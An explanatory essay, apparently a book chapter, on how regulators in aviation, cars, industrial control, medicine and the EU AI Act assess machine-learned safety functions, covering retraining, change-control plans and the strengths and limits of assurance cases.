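The US regulator, the FAA, states on its page *Technical Discipline* that the safety of learned systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. It prefers to start from real applications and agrees with each applicant on what evidence will count. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for starting with systems that no longer learn in service and with low-criticality functions.

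In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six things an applicant should measure in the finished model: how closely it fits the data, how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in that error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data covers all valid inputs. A formal proof could supply some of these measurements, such as sensitivity. For example, a verifier can prove that the heater's output never changes by more than its input does, so a sensor error of 0.05 can change the power by at most 0.05.

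The FAA defines unintended behaviour as what the model does outside its operating conditions. If a detector misses an aircraft on a clear day within those conditions, the miss counts towards its expected error, and the developer only has to keep that error within the agreed limit. This is a big change from DO-178C, under which a fault that made conventional code ignore an aircraft would violate a requirement, and engineers would normally have to correct it.

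The FAA objects that the new joint standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. The objection seems sound, because people can read each step of a conventional design, whereas a perfectly documented training run can still produce a bad network. But tests of the finished network cover only a sample of its possible inputs, so regulators will probably need evidence about both the process and the model.

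People can read each step of a conventional design, but a perfectly documented training run can still produce a bad network. Tests of the finished network can cover only a sample of possible inputs, so regulators will probably need both training records and test results.

### The joint standard is still a draft

The joint standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. A committee of companies, regulators and universities has worked on it since 2019. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards with an early list of the committee's objectives. Only three of the standards covered more than half of the objectives.

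The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. Its first US ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and a European consultation followed in August and September 2025. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

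The first edition of the standard covers functions up to level C and the equivalent levels for air traffic control software. The model must learn from labelled examples and stay unchanged in service. If a safety assessment puts the function at level A or B, developers can't use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for those levels.

Formal methods have a modest place in this system. EASA is exploring proofs about networks as an acceptable kind of evidence, along with monitors and automatically generated tests. A developer could use a verifier to show that a network is robust around chosen images, but would still have to meet the data requirements, run the independent tests and complete the checks on the aircraft's computer. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds and accepted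 error, which is a statistical standard.

### How close learned functions are to flying

The best-documented US case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins and the FAA chose it because the stakes are low: it is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore its advice. They have agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance, but that agreement does not certify a product. The network replaces a slower algorithm, so engineers can presumably calculate reference answers for as many test cases as they like, which makes it much easier to check than a camera system.

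Daedalean is seeking level C approval for a more ambitious system, a traffic detector that looks for other aircraft in camera images. AIN (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA had finished two of four audits and that the company expected approval by the end of that year. EASA's AI programme manager later suggested early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. There is no clear public record of an approval since.

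Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first AI approval to go to a system that warns pilots when they are about to overrun the runway. EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026, but it may not use machine learning. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions "predictive algorithms", a term that also covers a formula for braking distance.

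### Where other standards recommend proof

Other industries also treat proof as one method among several, even for conventional software.

| Rules | Position on formal proof of conventional software |
|---|---|
| Aviation (DO-178C with DO-333) | Optional at every level |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | Recommended at the two highest of four levels |
| Industrial control (IEC 61508) | Recommended at levels 2 and 3, highly recommended at level 4 |
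| Medical devices (FDA) | No general requirement |

"Highly recommended" in IEC 61508 means that a developer who skips a method must explain why. These recommendations weren't written with trained networks in mind, and developers couldn't apply them to a network that lacks a full specification.

### Cars

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming mistake. A detector that runs exactly as its developers trained it and still misses a pedestrian hasn't malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. Developers following it set safety requirements for the learned component, derive data requirements from them, test the result and watch how it performs on the road. They then have to explain why this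 evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles without a human driver, is built around an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. Developers write the case, which must address long lists of topics and be independently assessed. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate or prescribe a test. Phil Koopman, whose criticism of aggregate crash figures came up earlier, led the drafting.

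American carmakers declare that their cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval. The regulator steps in if it finds a defect. Waymo's driverless taxis are probably the most critical learned system on public roads, but the federal government never certified their software, though California requires permits. European authorities approve vehicle types in advance. In 2021, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which takes over in slow motorway traffic and lets the driver look away from the road. Drive Pilot combines learned image recognition with lidar, radar and other sensors. The approval covers the whole system, so it doesn't show that the image recognition would be safe enough alone.

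### Industrial control

IEC 61508 is the most restrictive of these standards. Its list of software techniques mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and recommends against this use at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. IEC 61511, the version for chemical plants and refineries, has no separate route for trained networks. Developers who want to use a general-purpose programming language must follow IEC 61508 instead.

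ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives advice but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle the first with existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is good enough for the third. The report also distinguishes between networks that carry out a safety function, those that help engineers develop one, and those that run outside it but still affect it.

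The last of these uses is easy to overlook because the network is not part of the safety system, but it can still make that system's requirements stricter. Take the chemical reactor from earlier, which overheats once in ten years and has a valve that may fail on one demand in 5,000. Suppose the owner lets a network control the process, and it increases output by running the reactor hotter. If the reactor now overheats once a year, the valve must fail on no more than one demand in 50,000 to keep explosions equally rare. That raises the valve's required level from 3 to 4.

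There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public example of a learned safety function certified at level 2 or above. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess safety components whose machine-learned behaviour can keep evolving.

### Medical devices

Medical regulators have the most experience with approving machine-learned software. In 1995, the FDA approved PAPNET, which used neural networks to find suspicious cells in cervical smears that people had already judged normal. The agency now lists more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology. It cleared most of them because they were similar enough to a device already on the market. Makers support their claims mainly with tests on images from patients with known diagnoses, and sometimes with trials that compare doctors using the device with doctors working alone.

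IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, is a strong candidate for the most critical learned function. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist looking at them. In a trial with 900 patients, it found 87.4% of the people who had more than mild damage, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others.

A failure rate like that would be unacceptable for flight controls. It can be acceptable in diabetic eye screening because many people with diabetes never get the recommended eye examination, the eye disease usually progresses slowly, and a later examination may catch what the first one missed. The FDA compares a device's benefits with its risks, much like the break-even calculation for everyday tools, but it does so on the patient's behalf.

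### What happens after retraining

Correcting the altimeter program changes only one line, so engineers can work out which requirements that line affects and repeat only the tests for those requirements. Retraining can change every weight, so engineers can't rule out any of the tests as unaffected.

The average can also hide new mistakes. Suppose the old network gets 200 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new one gets 150 wrong. The new network may have corrected 110 old errors and made 60 new ones. If the new errors mostly involve children, the update could make the system more dangerous despite the lower error rate.

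Aviation developers freeze the model before flight. Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that the company trains the algorithm, verifies it on a separate dataset and then locks it so that it doesn't change in flight. Better versions can follow as periodic updates. EASA's guidance requires developers to analyse which evidence still holds even after a change of computer. IEC 61508 also requires them to analyse the impact of each change and repeat the affected work, which could mean most of the work for a retrained network.

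Under UN rules that apply in Europe, carmakers need an approved process for software updates, and an extended approval if an update affects what the authorities originally approved. US carmakers can release a retrained model without prior approval. If it turns out to be unsafe, they have to recall it, as Waymo did after its cars passed stopped school buses.

The FDA allows makers to get future changes approved in advance. A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

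- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The maker can release the new version without another application, but only if it passes the tests in the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

The plan has to prevent makers from retrying until they get lucky. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a company tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

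$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

When developers test every version on the same images, they gradually learn which changes suit those images, which makes the results less independent. Using new test data for each release avoids this but requires finding more patients with known diagnoses.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk, including many safety components, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. The systems must also cope with errors and faults, for which the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans. The Act sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require a proof.

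An amending law postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The Act applies to aircraft and cars through each sector's rules, which is one reason EASA is writing its own rules.

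The Act's rules on retraining are similar to the FDA's. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

### Whether an assurance case is enough

Where rules don't prescribe a method, developers usually rely on an assurance case. Suppose a company wants to show that its car will stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. A small part of the case might look like this:

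| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops for at least 999 of 1,000 such buses |
| Argument | The car stops if it recognises the bus 50 metres away, and it nearly always does |
| Evidence | 3,000 test encounters without a failure |
| Assumption | The buses and streets in the tests resemble those in service |

3,000 encounters without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence, by the earlier rule. The weak point is the assumption that the tests represent the conditions the software will face. If most of the tests took place in Phoenix, they provide little evidence of how the software will perform on a street in Austin where parked trucks hide the lights.

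Supporters of assurance cases argue that writing all this down makes such gaps visible. They also point out that a standard like DO-178C relies on an unwritten argument that meeting its 71 objectives makes catastrophic failure rare enough. Decades of safe flying suggest that this is true for conventional code, but nobody can assume it is true for a network. Bloomfield and Rushby favour assurance cases for this reason, provided that the people writing them also search for doubts that could defeat each claim and either resolve or admit them.

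Critics reply that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on separately written programs, made this objection in 2011 and wants analysts to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, when its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had left about 40% of the hazards open, and many people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. People may be tempted to assume the same about a driverless car with a good record.

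The Nimrod's flawed safety case was accepted, but that doesn't mean good ones are useless. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, and other industries use them too. But it is hard to show how much they help. A 2017 NASA-sponsored review by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill found little solid evidence on whether assurance cases work better than the alternatives. Independent reviewers who are paid to find flaws would probably improve them. UL 4600 moves toward this by requiring an independent assessment, but an assessor whom the developer chooses and pays has less reason to be harsh.

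Companies can also judge the safety of their own software. Aurora, which runs self-driving trucks in Texas, declared its safety case complete in April 2025 and began driverless deliveries days later. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, but said that safety did not require one. Outsiders had no good way to tell who was right, because most of the evidence behind the safety case was private.

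Researchers are testing whether arguments could support a level A function. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the Overarching Properties approach to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. This approach replaces the long list of objectives with three claims: the stated behaviour is the behaviour people want, the system carries it out under foreseeable conditions, and nothing else in the system does unacceptable harm. Each claim is hard to support for a learned system. The second, for example, needs evidence that sampling can't supply at this level.

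Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on 20 claims and the assessors are 99% sure of each, they can be only about 82% sure that all 20 are true, assuming the doubts are independent, and only 80% sure in the worst case. When a function is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours, a roughly one-in-five chance that at least one claim is false matters far more than the failure rate calculated from those claims.
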